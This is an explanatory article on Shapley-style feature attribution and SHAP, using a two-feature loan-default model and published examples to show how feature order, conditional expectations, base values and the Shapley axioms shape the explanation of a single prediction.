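# Shapley-style feature attribution: explaining one prediction as steps from the average prediction

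## The question and the terms: from an average prediction to one person's

Shapley-style feature attribution explains a single output of a prediction model. It takes the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for one individual, and divides that difference among the facts about the individual that the model used. The name comes from the Shapley value, a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied the rule to individual predictions in 2010, and its best-known form today is SHAP, a method and software package from 2017. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, count Shapley values among the most commonly used frameworks for explaining machine-learning models. Wang, Song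 and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, call SHAP the dominant method in that field.

A refused loan applicant can use such an explanation to learn why the bank's model put her risk of default well above the average applicant's. In the United States, the lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees this rule, and its *Comment for 1002.9* describes two acceptable ways to find those reasons when a scoring system made the decision. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. Both methods change the question from why she was refused to why her score differs from an average, and someone has to choose which applicants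 that average covers.

The comparison is easy on a traditional scorecard, which assigns points for each factor and adds them up. The shortfalls on the separate factors therefore add up to the shortfall in the total. The comparison is harder with modern prediction models because they often have no separate score for each factor.

### Models, features and additive explanations

A prediction model is a function f that takes a list of inputs and returns a number, here a probability of default. The inputs are its features, such as income, age of the account or number of missed payments, and x stands for one individual's values on all of them. An additive explanation of the prediction f(x) has the form

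f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M,

with one starting value φ₀ and one number for each of the M features. The list φ₁ to φ_M is the feature attribution. A positive number means that the feature moved the prediction up from the starting value, a negative one that it moved the prediction down.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write the same thing as g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M, where each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is missing. When every z is 0, the formula gives the starting value, φ₀. When every z is 1, it has to give the model's actual output, a property called efficiency, completeness or local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee found that six existing explanation methods already had this form, so although the form guarantees that the numbers add up, it doesn't determine how large each one should be.

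For a linear model with statistically independent features, the scorecard answer carries over. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, show that if f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_M x_M, then the Shapley attribution of feature j is β_j(x_j − E[x_j]), the feature's weight times the individual's distance from the average. If each missed payment adds 0.02 to the predicted risk, and the applicant has missed five where the average is one, missed payments account for 0.08. The starting value is the model's average prediction, β₀ + Σβ_jE[x_j]. (Lundberg and Lee print the intercept alone as the starting value in their version of this result. The sum then comes out right only if the weighted averages of the features happen to cancel.)

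### A loan model with two features

A toy model with two yes-or-no features shows what goes wrong when a model is not linear. Feature A is 1 if the applicant's income is unstable, and feature B is 1 if she has recently missed a payment.

| A: unstable income | B: recent missed payment | Share of applicants | Predicted default risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
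| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.80 |

Adding a fixed number of points for each factor cannot reproduce the last column, because a missed payment raises the predicted risk by 0.20 when income is stable (from 0.10 to 0.30) and by 0.60 when income is unstable (from 0.20 to 0.80). The features are also far from independent. Half of all applicants have an unstable income and half have missed a payment, but the share with a missed payment is 80% among applicants with an unstable income and 20% among those with a stable income.

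The average prediction over the whole population weights each row by its share:

0.4 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.41.

This is the base value, the number from which the explanation starts. The refused applicant is in the last row, with A = 1, B = 1 and a predicted risk of 0.80. An additive explanation has to split the gap of 0.80 − 0.41 = 0.39 between unstable income and the missed payment. The base value describes the population and need not match any individual applicant's prediction, and no applicant in the table has a predicted risk of 0.41.

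### Base value and base rate

The base value, 0.41, is the model's average prediction, not the share of applicants who default. That share is the base rate, and the table contains no information about it. If 35 of every 100 applicants default, the base rate is 0.35 and the model overstates risk by six percentage points on average. An explanation of the applicant's 0.80 still starts from 0.41, and its numbers still add up.

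Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, use the term mean calibration for the comparison of a medical risk model's average predicted risk with the overall event rate. They write that the two match on the data used to build the model but often differ in a new population. One of their examples is a model for obstructive coronary artery disease, developed on 5,677 patients, of whom 31% had the disease. Researchers in Innsbruck tested it on 4,888 of their own patients, and its risk estimates were too high even though 44% of these patients had the disease. An attribution that uses the Innsbruck patients as its population would start from the model's inflated average, which would mislead a doctor who took it for the local prevalence.

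Software can blur the distinction too. Olsen and colleagues mention that a common estimate of the starting value is the average outcome in the training data, which is a base rate. The substitution is harmless if the model's predictions are right on average for the population in question.

### What the model predicts when only some features are known

To split the 0.39, Shapley-style methods imagine an observer who knows the model and the population but at first nothing about the applicant. The observer's best guess at her prediction is the base value, 0.41. Then somebody tells the observer that her income is unstable. Of every 100 applicants, 50 have an unstable income: 10 of them have no missed payment and a predicted risk of 0.20, and 40 have a missed payment and a predicted risk of 0.80. The average over this subgroup is

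E[f | A = 1] = (10 × 0.20 + 40 × 0.80) / 50 = 34 / 50 = 0.68.

Had the observer heard about the missed payment instead, the relevant subgroup would have been the 50 applicants with B = 1, of whom 10 have a stable income and a predicted risk of 0.30:

E[f | B = 1] = (10 × 0.30 + 40 × 0.80) / 50 = 35 / 50 = 0.70.

Each of these is a conditional expectation, the average prediction among individuals who share the known feature values. Once the observer knows both facts, everyone in the subgroup has the prediction 0.80, so the average is also 0.80. For continuous features, such as income in dollars, an integral replaces the sum.

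Aas and colleagues grant that a conditional median could also summarise the subgroup's predictions, but they prefer the expectation because it reflects the whole distribution, is the usual estimator in prediction problems, and minimises the squared error when used as a guess at f(x). In the loan model, this choice affects the attributions. Four in five applicants with an unstable income have a predicted risk of 0.80, so the median for that group is already 0.80. If the explanation used medians and introduced income first, adding the missed payment would leave the median unchanged, and the missed payment would get zero in that ordering.

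### The 2017 definition of SHAP

The rule that assigns a prediction to each set of known features is the value function, v(S), where S is the set of features that the observer knows. SHAP uses the conditional expectation:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Here X is a random member of the population, and the condition X_S = x_S restricts the average to people who match the individual on the features in S. For the refused applicant, v is 0.41 with nothing known, 0.68 with A known, 0.70 with B known and 0.80 with both known. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values as the Shapley values of this function. A feature's SHAP value is the change in v when the observer learns that feature, averaged over all the orders in which the observer might learn the features. Among additive explanations, only this average satisfies a particular set of axioms.

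Lundberg and Lee (2016) had set out the idea a year earlier, in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, under the name "expectation Shapley values". They treated each input as either known or missing. They used an expectation because most models cannot run with an arbitrary part of their input left blank, so one cannot delete the missed payment and see what the model predicts. An older technique, Shapley regression values, avoids this problem by training a new model for every subset of the features, which for 20 features means more than a million models. Averaging the existing model's predictions requires no retraining, and the explanation still describes the model used to refuse the loan.

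The first figure of the 2017 paper shows the path from the base value E[f] to the prediction f(x) along a line, with one step per feature. According to its caption, the diagram shows a single ordering of the features. If the model is non-linear or the features are dependent, the size of each step depends on the order, and the SHAP values are averages over all orderings. The loan model is non-linear and its features are dependent, so its step sizes depend on the order.

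The charts that users of the software see look very much like that figure. According to the SHAP documentation, the waterfall plot shows features moving the output from a prior expectation under the background data to the final prediction, and the software sorts the features by magnitude. Each bar is already an average over orderings, and its place in the sequence reflects its size. A reader who takes the level after the first bar to be the model's prediction based on that feature alone will usually be wrong.

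### Three choices

In their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, which they sort into five kinds. Two kinds concern other families of methods, which perturb the input locally or pass scores backwards through a neural network. The other three, which they call path, value function and reference, correspond to choices that anyone explaining the applicant's 0.39 has to make.

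The order matters because the changes that the features produce alone don't sum to the gap of 0.39. Learning about the income moves the expectation from 0.41 to 0.68, a change of 0.27. Learning only about the missed payment moves it from 0.41 to 0.70, a change of 0.29. These changes sum to 0.56, which is 0.17 more than the gap. The excess arises because each fact makes the other more likely, so whichever comes first already carries part of the information in the second. To get steps that sum to 0.39, we have to choose an order or a way of combining several orders.

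The result also depends on how unknown features are averaged. The figure of 0.68 uses the rate of missed payments among applicants with an unstable income, which is 80%. Ignoring what the observer knows about income and using the population's rate of 50% would give 0.50. Lundberg and Lee use this simpler average as an approximation in computation, so the name SHAP covers both.

The starting point determines what the prediction is compared with. Aas and colleagues illustrate this with a driver's predicted risk of crashing. Shapley values explain the difference between his prediction and the average for everyone with a driving licence. LIME, which fits a simple model around the individual, explains the difference from the average for people similar to him. The second method in the CFPB's comment would also change the refused applicant's starting point. Suppose the bank lends up to a predicted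 risk of 0.30. The applicants who only just qualify then have a stable income and a missed payment, and the gap to explain is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. She has also missed a payment, so the whole 0.50 is attributed to her unstable income. If she were instead compared with applicants who have an unstable income and a clean record, at 0.20, the gap would be 0.60 and all of it would be attributed to the missed payment.

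## Revealing features one at a time in a fixed order

The simplest way to get steps that add up to the gap of 0.39 is to choose one order and keep to it. Number the features 1 to M in the order in which the observer learns them, and write v_k for the expected prediction once the observer knows the first k:

v_k = E[f(X) | X₁ = x₁, …, X_k = x_k].

The contribution of the k-th feature is the change that it makes to this expectation, Δ_k = v_k − v_{k−1}. Adding up all M contributions gives

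(v₁ − v₀) + (v₂ − v₁) + … + (v_M − v_{M−1}) = v_M − v₀ = f(x) − E[f(X)],

because every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum comes out right for any model, any population and any order.

If the observer learns about the refused applicant's unstable income first, it gets +0.27 and the missed payment gets the remaining 0.80 − 0.68 = +0.12. If the observer learns about the missed payment first, it gets +0.29 and unstable income gets 0.80 − 0.70 = +0.10. A lender who had to name one main reason for the refusal could get either unstable income or the missed payment by choosing the order.

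### When the order matters

The order makes no difference if the model is additive and the features are independent. An additive model has the form f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + g_M(x_M), with no term that combines features. Because the features are independent, learning some of them doesn't change what the observer expects of the others. When the observer learns feature j, only that feature's term changes, from its population average to its actual value. The step is therefore g_j(x_j) − E[g_j(X_j)] wherever j comes in the order.

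Neither condition is enough alone. Suppose first that the loan model stays the same but the two features are independent, with a quarter of the applicants in each row of the table. Then suppose that the population stays the same but the model is additive, with predicted risks of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, so that unstable income always adds 0.10 and a missed payment always adds 0.20. The applicant with both problems gets these steps:

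| Model | Features | Income first: income, payment | Payment first: income, payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Dependent | +0.27, +0.12 | +0.10, +0.29 |
| Original | Independent | +0.15, +0.30 | +0.25, +0.20 |
| Additive | Dependent | +0.11, +0.04 | +0.02, +0.13 |
| Additive | Independent | +0.05, +0.10 | +0.05, +0.10 |

Dependence here gives more credit to the feature revealed first, whereas the interaction in the original model gives more to the one revealed second, because the extra risk from having both problems appears only once the observer knows about both. In the original population the effect of dependence is larger, so each feature gets more credit when it is revealed first.

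The two effects can also cancel. If 61% of applicants with an unstable income had missed a payment, rather than 80%, and 39% of those with a stable income had missed one, both orders would give this applicant +0.19 for income and +0.23 for the missed payment. The orders would agree even though the model was no closer to additive. Agreement between orders for one person is therefore weak evidence that a model has no interactions.

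### Steps that average to zero

In probability theory, a sequence of expectations that someone updates as information comes in is a Doob martingale. Sason (2011), in *On Refined Versions of the Azuma-Hoeffding Inequality with Applications in Information Theory*, describes it much like the observer in the loan example: at the beginning one knows nothing about a quantity and estimates it by its expectation, and each step reveals more until one knows it exactly. The defining property is that the next step is zero on average, given everything known so far:

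E[Δ_k | X₁, …, X_{k−1}] = 0.

This holds because a group's average equals the average of its subgroups' averages, weighted by subgroup size. If the observer could expect the next fact to raise the estimate, the current estimate would be too low.

For the loan model, with income first, the steps for all four types of applicant are:

| Income | Missed payment | Share | Step for income | Step for payment | Prediction |
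|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | No | 0.4 | −0.27 | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Unstable | No | 0.1 | +0.27 | −0.48 | 0.20 |
| Stable | Yes | 0.1 | −0.27 | +0.16 | 0.30 |
| Unstable | Yes | 0.4 | +0.27 | +0.12 | 0.80 |

Half of the applicants get +0.27 for income and half get −0.27. Among those with an unstable income, four in five then get +0.12 for a missed payment and one in five gets −0.48 for having none, so the average is 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.48 = 0. The refused applicant's +0.12 is small partly because the observer already thought a missed payment likely, and would have been far more surprised by a clean record.

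The variances of the steps add up too. Whatever the first step was, the second averages to zero, so the product of the two steps also averages to zero and they are uncorrelated. The variance of their sum is then the sum of their variances:

Var(f) = Var(Δ₁) + Var(Δ₂) + … + Var(Δ_M).

With income first, the variance of the first step is 0.27² = 0.0729, and the variance of the second is 0.4 × 0.04² + 0.1 × 0.48² + 0.1 × 0.16² + 0.4 × 0.12² = 0.0320. They add up to 0.1049, the variance of the model's predictions over all applicants. With the missed payment first, the variances are 0.0841 for the missed payment and 0.0208 for income, with the same total.

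These variances measure how much a feature matters across the population. The mathematician Ilya Sobol based a global importance measure on them in the 1990s. A feature's first-order Sobol index is the variance of its step when it comes first, as a share of the total variance. Its total index is the same share when the feature comes last. The first-order indices are 69% for income and 80% for the missed payment, and the total indices are 20% and 31%. Sobol worked with independent inputs, for which the first-order indices never sum to more than 100%. Here they sum to about 150% because each feature carries information about the other. In 2014 the statistician Art Owen proposed averaging each feature's share of the variance over all orders, which gives 45% to income and 55% to the missed payment.

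### Break-down plots

Explaining a prediction with a single order requires a rule for choosing that order. Staniak and Biecek (2018), in *Explanations of Model Predictions with live and breakDown Packages*, use a greedy search that fills one place in the order at a time. The step-up version starts with no features known and repeatedly adds the one that moves the expected prediction farthest from the average. The step-down version starts with all features known and repeatedly removes the one whose removal changes the prediction least, so the less important features end up late in the order.

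With the conditional expectations used so far, both versions put the refused applicant's missed payment first. Revealing it first moves the expectation by 0.29, compared with 0.27 for income. Removing it when all features are known moves the expectation by 0.12, compared with 0.10 for income. A difference of only 0.02 decides the order in each version, but the resulting chart makes the missed payment look almost three times as important as income (+0.29 against +0.10).

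The chart is a waterfall, in which each bar starts where the previous one ended. Staniak and Biecek demonstrate it on a model that predicts the quality of Portuguese wines from 11 chemical properties. The average prediction is 5.613, and the model predicts 5.032 for the fifth wine in the data. Starting from the average, the bars are alcohol content at −0.318, volatile acidity at −0.193, sulphates at −0.068 and pH at −0.083. Four smaller negative bars follow, then free sulphur dioxide at +0.004, fixed acidity at +0.024 and citric acid at +0.144.

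Citric acid comes last because of the step-up rule, although its contribution is the third largest. Once the expectation is well below the average, a feature that raises the expectation moves it back towards the average, so the search adds that feature last. A reader who expects the bars to run from most to least important would overlook citric acid.

Staniak and Biecek compare these numbers with Shapley values for the same wine. Alcohol hardly changes (−0.31), but sulphates go from −0.07 to −0.19, and fixed acidity changes sign, from +0.02 to −0.06. They prefer the greedy order because it is faster and, in their view, easier to interpret. Speed matters because 11 features can be arranged in almost 40 million orders. They left testing how well people understand the charts for later research.

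The package also treats unknown features differently from the observer in the loan example. Staniak and Biecek define the expected prediction as a conditional expectation, but they estimate it by overwriting the known features in every row of the data with the individual's values and averaging the model's predictions. This is the simpler average that gave 0.50 instead of 0.68 for the refused applicant's income. For her missed payment, it gives 0.55 instead of 0.70. The missed payment still comes first, but its contribution is now +0.14 and income's is +0.25.

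These numbers also add up to 0.39, but they no longer have the martingale property. With income first, substitution gives a step of +0.09 to each applicant with an unstable income and −0.21 to each applicant with a stable one. These steps average −0.06 instead of zero, and the variances of the steps no longer have to add up to the variance of the predictions.

### The case against additive explanations

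Alicja Gosiewska and Biecek later argued in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2020) that a list of separate contributions is the wrong kind of explanation for many models. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. It predicts a 96.4% chance of survival for a two-year-old boy in second class. In both of the orders they compare, being male comes first and lowers the expected prediction by 19 percentage points. If class comes next, second class lowers it by another 6.6 points and his age then adds 81.2. If age comes before class, age adds 26.6 points and second class adds 48, so the sign of the class contribution depends on the order.

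The order changes the attributions because second class was linked to lower survival among male passengers overall but higher survival among boys. According to the textbook chapter *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, 20.5% of the men and boys on board survived, compared with 13.5% of those in second class. Eleven of the twelve boys in second class survived, or 91.7%. With class first, second class therefore gets −7 percentage points and being a boy gets +78.2. Among boys in all classes, the survival rate was 40.7%, so with age first, being a boy gets +20.2 and second class gets +51.

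Gosiewska and Biecek measure this with an interaction term, the part of a joint effect that the two separate effects leave unexplained:

Δ_ij = E[f | x_i, x_j] − E[f | x_i] − E[f | x_j] + E[f].

For the boys in second class, the separate effects would predict a survival rate of 20.5 − 7 + 20.2 = 33.7%, but the actual rate is 58 points higher. An interaction can also be negative, as in the same chapter's example of a model's prediction for an eight-year-old boy who travelled first class on a fare of 72. First class alone raises the average prediction by 0.185 and the fare alone by 0.143, but together they raise it by only 0.098. A fare of 72 is high for the ship but below the median for first class, so the combination indicates a cheap first-class ticket.

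The iBreakDown method calculates the effect of every feature and the interaction term of every pair, sorts them by size, and works down the list. When a pair comes up before either of its members, the two features share one bar. For the two-year-old boy, age and class together get +53.5 points. The total gap is still about 55.6 points, so if the bars add up as the method requires, being male now gets about +2 instead of −19. The merged explanation still uses a single order, which affects the bars.

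Whether iBreakDown gives the refused applicant one bar or two depends on whether it uses conditional expectations or substitution. With conditional expectations, her interaction term is 0.80 − 0.68 − 0.70 + 0.41 = −0.17, which is smaller in magnitude than either separate effect, so she would get two ordinary bars. With substitution, the term is 0.80 − 0.50 − 0.55 + 0.41 = +0.16, which is larger than either separate effect (0.09 and 0.14), so she would get one bar of +0.39 for both problems together. The single bar correctly shows that the model treats the two problems as much worse in combination, but it doesn't give her the split she asked for.

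Gosiewska and Biecek also propose drawing many random orders for the same prediction and showing the range of each feature's contributions. They call this range the uncertainty of the explanation, but it comes only from changing the order and isn't statistical uncertainty, because the model, the data and the individual stay the same. For the refused applicant, the complete range is 0.10 to 0.27 for income and 0.12 to 0.29 for the missed payment, and more data would not narrow it.

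To find out how common interactions are, researchers ran iBreakDown on 28 datasets with four models each, explaining 50 predictions per model, or 5,600 in all. They write that about 71% of the explanations contain interactions, but the counts in their tables come to about 36% overall and 51% for random forests. Interactions are still common enough to matter, but these counts don't support the researchers' conclusion that most explanations contained them.

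Some of the detected interactions are also suspect. One of the four models was a boosted ensemble of one-split trees, which is additive by design, yet the method reported interactions in about 15% of its explanations. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these to correlations in the data. That would make sense if the method used conditional expectations, but if iBreakDown substitutes values as the earlier package does, an additive model's interaction terms are exactly zero, however strong the correlations. In that case, the output scale is a likelier cause. Boosted classifiers of this type usually add up their terms in log-odds, and converting the sum to a probability creates interactions.

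### Letting a tree choose the order

A decision tree already puts features in an order. It tests one feature at a time, and each result sends the individual down one branch until the path ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction. Ando Saabas used this order in a blog post, *Why model interpretation?*, and in a software package, treeinterpreter. Each point on the path has a group of training cases with an average outcome. When a test moves the individual to a smaller group, Saabas credits the change in the average to the feature tested. The average at the top of the tree plus all these changes equals the prediction. A feature tested several times is credited with several changes, and a feature never tested on the path gets zero. For a random forest, he averages the contributions over the trees. *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method*, a 2013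 paper, also uses feature contributions in forests.

The starting value here is the average outcome, or base rate. In a single tree, it equals the base value on the training data because each leaf predicts the average outcome of its own cases. The steps also average to zero over those cases. Which feature the tree tests next depends only on the results of earlier tests.

Two different trees can compute the loan model exactly. One splits on income and then on missed payments, and it gives the refused applicant +0.27 for income and +0.12 for the missed payment. The other splits on missed payments first and gives +0.10 for income and +0.29 for the missed payment. Both trees make the same prediction for every applicant, so the explanations differ only because of the order of the splits.

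The training algorithm determines which tree the lender gets. A standard regression tree starts with the question that removes the most variance. Here that is the question about missed payments, which removes 0.0841, compared with 0.0729 for income. In a random forest, each split is limited to a random selection of features, so some trees start with income. If 30% of them did, the forest would give income 0.3 × 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.15 and the missed payment 0.24. These are averages over orders, weighted in a way that depends on training. A Shapley value weights all orders equally, and *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives a fast algorithm for computing Shapley values for tree models.

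A reader of Saabas's post noticed another effect of the tree's structure. He compared two houses that differed only in living area and found that the contributions of other features differed too. The number of rooms, for instance, contributed −96 for one house and −44 for the other. Saabas replied that when two houses go different ways at a single split near the top, they can end up in branches that split on completely different features.

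In *Random forest interpretation* (2016), Saabas himself described a case where the method clearly fails. Suppose the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is present, and all four combinations are equally common. The average is 0.5 at the top of the tree and still 0.5 after the first split. The second split moves it to 0 or 1, so the feature used second gets all the credit, although neither feature is informative without the other.

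His remedy was to credit each change jointly to all the features on the path so far, so once the path includes two features, the whole change goes to the pair. For the refused applicant, the tree that starts with income would then give +0.27 to income and +0.12 to income and the missed payment jointly. The tree that starts with the missed payment would give +0.29 to the missed payment and +0.10 to the pair. The lender's explanation would therefore still depend on which tree training produced.

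## Averaging over all orders: the Shapley value

The Shapley value avoids having to choose an order by averaging over all of them with equal weight. The refused applicant has two features, so there are two orders. Her unstable income moves the expected prediction by 0.27 if the observer learns about it first and by 0.10 if second, so its Shapley value is (0.27 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.185. The missed payment's Shapley value is (0.12 + 0.29) / 2 = 0.205. The two values add up to 0.39 because the steps in each order add up to 0.39.

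With n features there are n! orders, and the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = (1/n!) Σ_π [v(P_π ∪ {i}) − v(P_π)],

where π runs over all orders and P_π is the set of features that come before i in π. The size of a step depends on which features the observer already knows, but not on the sequence in which the observer learned them. All orders that put the same set S before i therefore contribute the same step, and it is enough to count them. The features in S can come in |S|! sequences, and the features after i in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences, so

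φ_i = Σ_S [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over all sets of features that don't include i.

With three features A, B and C, feature A comes first in two of the six orders, follows only B in one, follows only C in one, and comes last in two, so the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. For any n, the sets of a given size that can precede feature i have a combined weight of 1/n, because the feature is equally likely to be in each position. There are fewer very small and very large sets to share that weight, so a single step counts most when the observer knows almost nothing or almost everything. In the wine model with 11 features, the step from knowing nothing has a weight of 1/11, while a step that follows five particular features has a weight of 1/2,772. The subset formula also requires only 2,048 expected predictions, instead of a calculation for each of almost 40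 million orders.

The version of this formula in Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper has an error. It sums over sets that include feature i but uses the weights for sets without it, so the weight for the full set contains the factorial of −1, which is undefined. Van Batenburg's 2025 bachelor's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives an example with three features, one of them missing, in which the attributions from the printed formula sum to 1 instead of the correct 2.

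### From coalitions to predictions

Shapley's 1953 paper is about players rather than features. In it, v(S) is the amount that a coalition S can earn by itself, and each player gets the amount she adds when she joins, averaged over all orders in which the players might arrive. In 1985 Peyton Young derived the same rule from a different set of properties, and Lundberg and Lee later used those properties for SHAP.

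In 2001, Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin applied the Shapley value to linear regression, where correlated predictors make the usual coefficients hard to interpret. Their method, Shapley regression values, treats the predictors as players and divides the variance explained by the full model among them. This measures each predictor's importance across a whole dataset, so it can't explain the prediction for an individual loan applicant.

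Štrumbelj and Kononenko, with Marko Robnik-Šikonja, turned to individual predictions in 2009 but still retrained the model for every subset of features. In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko replaced the retraining with averages of the existing model's predictions and sampled orders instead of going through all of them. Their 2014 paper extended the method from classification to regression. According to the history in Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, the 2014 paper assumes that features are independent and that each feature's values are equally common. Under these assumptions, each row of the loan model's table would count for a quarter of the applicants, the starting value would be 0.35, and the applicant would get 0.20 for income and 0.25 for the missed payment.

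Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick published Quantitative Input Influence in 2016. Their method keeps each feature's real frequencies but treats the features as independent. Half of the loan applicants have each problem, so this again puts a quarter of them in each row and gives 0.20 and 0.25. The method can also explain quantities other than a single prediction, such as a difference in outcomes between groups.

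Lundberg and Lee were therefore not the first to explain predictions with Shapley values. Their definition keeps the dependence between features, which is why the applicant gets 0.185 and 0.205. They also connected the Shapley value to methods such as LIME that had developed separately, and argued that it was the only acceptable choice for all of them.

### Four axioms and one solution

The argument for the Shapley value rests on axioms, properties that a fair division ought to have. The standard four are:

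- Efficiency: the attributions sum to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the set of all features.
- Symmetry: if features i and j always change v by the same amount when added to the same set of other features, they get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions for those two.

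All four conditions apply to v, not to the model. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which the model adds two independent features, each of which can be 1 or 2. When both are 2, the feature for which 2 is rarer gets the larger attribution, although the model treats the features identically. With conditional expectations, a feature that the model ignores can also change v and so receive credit.

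We can see why only one rule satisfies the axioms by splitting v into parts, one for each set of features. A single feature's part is the change it makes alone, which is 0.27 for income and 0.29 for the missed payment. A pair's part is its interaction term, which is −0.17 for the applicant. The part for three features is their joint change minus the parts of all the single features and pairs among them, and larger sets follow the same pattern. Game theorists call these parts Harsanyi dividends, and any value function is the sum of its dividends and its starting value.

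Suppose a value function has only one dividend d, which belongs to a set T and appears once the observer knows every feature in T. Features outside T never change the value, so they get zero by the dummy axiom. The features in T are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts by symmetry. These amounts sum to d by efficiency, so each feature in T gets d/|T|. By additivity, a feature's attribution under any v is the sum of its equal shares of the dividends of all sets that contain it. For the applicant, income gets 0.27 − 0.085 = 0.185 and the missed payment gets 0.29 − 0.085 = 0.205. The average over orders also satisfies all four axioms, so it must be the same rule.

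Young replaced the dummy and additivity axioms with strong monotonicity. This condition requires that if every possible step of a feature is at least as large in one value function as in another, its attribution is at least as large too. A feature whose steps are identical in both must therefore get the same attribution in both.

On the loan model, his argument starts by removing the missed payment's own dividend of 0.29 from v. Income's two possible steps are still 0.27 and 0.10, so its attribution can't change. Removing income's own 0.27 as well leaves the missed payment's steps as they were after the first removal. Only the joint −0.17 remains, and symmetry gives each feature half of it, −0.085. Restoring income's 0.27 brings the total to 0.10. The missed payment still gets −0.085, so income gets 0.185. That is also income's attribution in the original v, and efficiency leaves 0.205 for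 the missed payment.

Without symmetry, nothing determines how to split the −0.17 between the two features. If we assign all of it to the missed payment, income gets 0.27 and the missed payment gets 0.12, the same as when income is revealed first.

### The gap in the 2017 theorem

In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee listed efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity as the conditions of Young's result. In Theorem 1 of their 2017 paper, they omit symmetry and state that only the Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is efficiency, and consistency is their name for strong monotonicity. Missingness means that a feature absent from the individual's input gets zero. No feature is absent in the loan model, so this condition has no effect there. They write that Young's remaining axiom, symmetry, is redundant in this setting and refer to a proof in the supplement.

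The theorem is false as stated, and an appendix by Sundararajan and Najmi contains a counterexample. The model multiplies three independent features, x₁x₂x₃, each of which is 1 with a small probability ε and otherwise 0. All three are 1 for the individual being explained. If the attribution method always reveals x₁, then x₂, then x₃, the expected prediction rises from ε³ to ε², then to ε and finally to 1. With ε = 0.1, the attributions are 0.009, 0.09 and 0.9, whereas the Shapley value gives 0.333 to each feature. As ε approaches 0, the fixed order's attribution to x₃ approaches 1 and the other two approach 0.

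The fixed order still meets all three conditions. Its steps add up to the full gap, and an absent feature gets zero. It is also consistent. Each attribution is one of the feature's possible steps, so if a change of model makes none of those steps smaller, the attribution cannot shrink.

Van Batenburg locates the mistake in the supplement's proof that consistency implies symmetry. Lundberg and Lee exchange the two features in an inequality to get the reverse inequality, but this exchange is valid only if symmetry already holds. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, a comment on the 2017 paper, also identifies the theorem as wrong. It describes symmetry as the condition that keeps outside knowledge, such as the usual order of measurement, from influencing the explanation. Sarpong and Commey restated the uncorrected theorem, with the same three conditions,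 in July 2026.

Restoring symmetry repairs the theorem, but only if symmetry is limited to features that are present. Suppose one feature is present, another is absent, and both would change v by the same amounts. The absent feature gets zero by missingness, so under unrestricted symmetry the present one also gets zero, and the attributions can't sum to the prediction. Van Batenburg limits both symmetry and consistency to present features and proves that the Shapley value is then the only solution.

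The correction weakens the case against rival methods. Lundberg and Lee concluded that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency, but using a single order violates neither, provided the order is fixed in advance. The greedy order in Staniak and Biecek's break-down plots depends on the model, so it can violate consistency. With their substitution method, the applicant's missed payment came first and her income got 0.25. Suppose the lender raises the predicted risk for applicants with an unstable income and no missed payment from 0.20 to 0.32. Income's step grows from 0.09 to about 0.14 when it is revealed first and stays at 0.25 when it is revealed second. But income now moves the prediction more than the missed payment does, so it comes first, and its attribution falls from 0.25 to 0.14 while its Shapley value rises from 0.17 to 0.19.

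### Asymmetric Shapley values

Symmetry forces the equal weights, so it needs its own justification. It seems reasonable when nothing distinguishes the features except their effect on v. But people often know that one feature causes another. If the lender believes that an unstable income leads to missed payments and hardly ever the reverse, it could argue that income deserves credit for the missed payments it causes.

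Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) argue in *Asymmetric Shapley values* that symmetry can be undesirable when features carry the same information. If x₁ completely determines x₂, symmetry splits the credit evenly between them, but a user might want all of it to go to the cause. They replace the equal weights 1/n! with any non-negative weights w(π) that sum to 1. To favour root causes, they give equal weight to every order in which known causes come before their effects, and zero weight to all other orders. If the user has no causal knowledge, the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

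For the refused applicant, only the order with income first remains, so income gets 0.27 and the missed payment gets 0.12. The ordinary Shapley values are 0.185 for income and 0.205 for the missed payment, so the causal assumption changes which factor counts as the main reason for the refusal.

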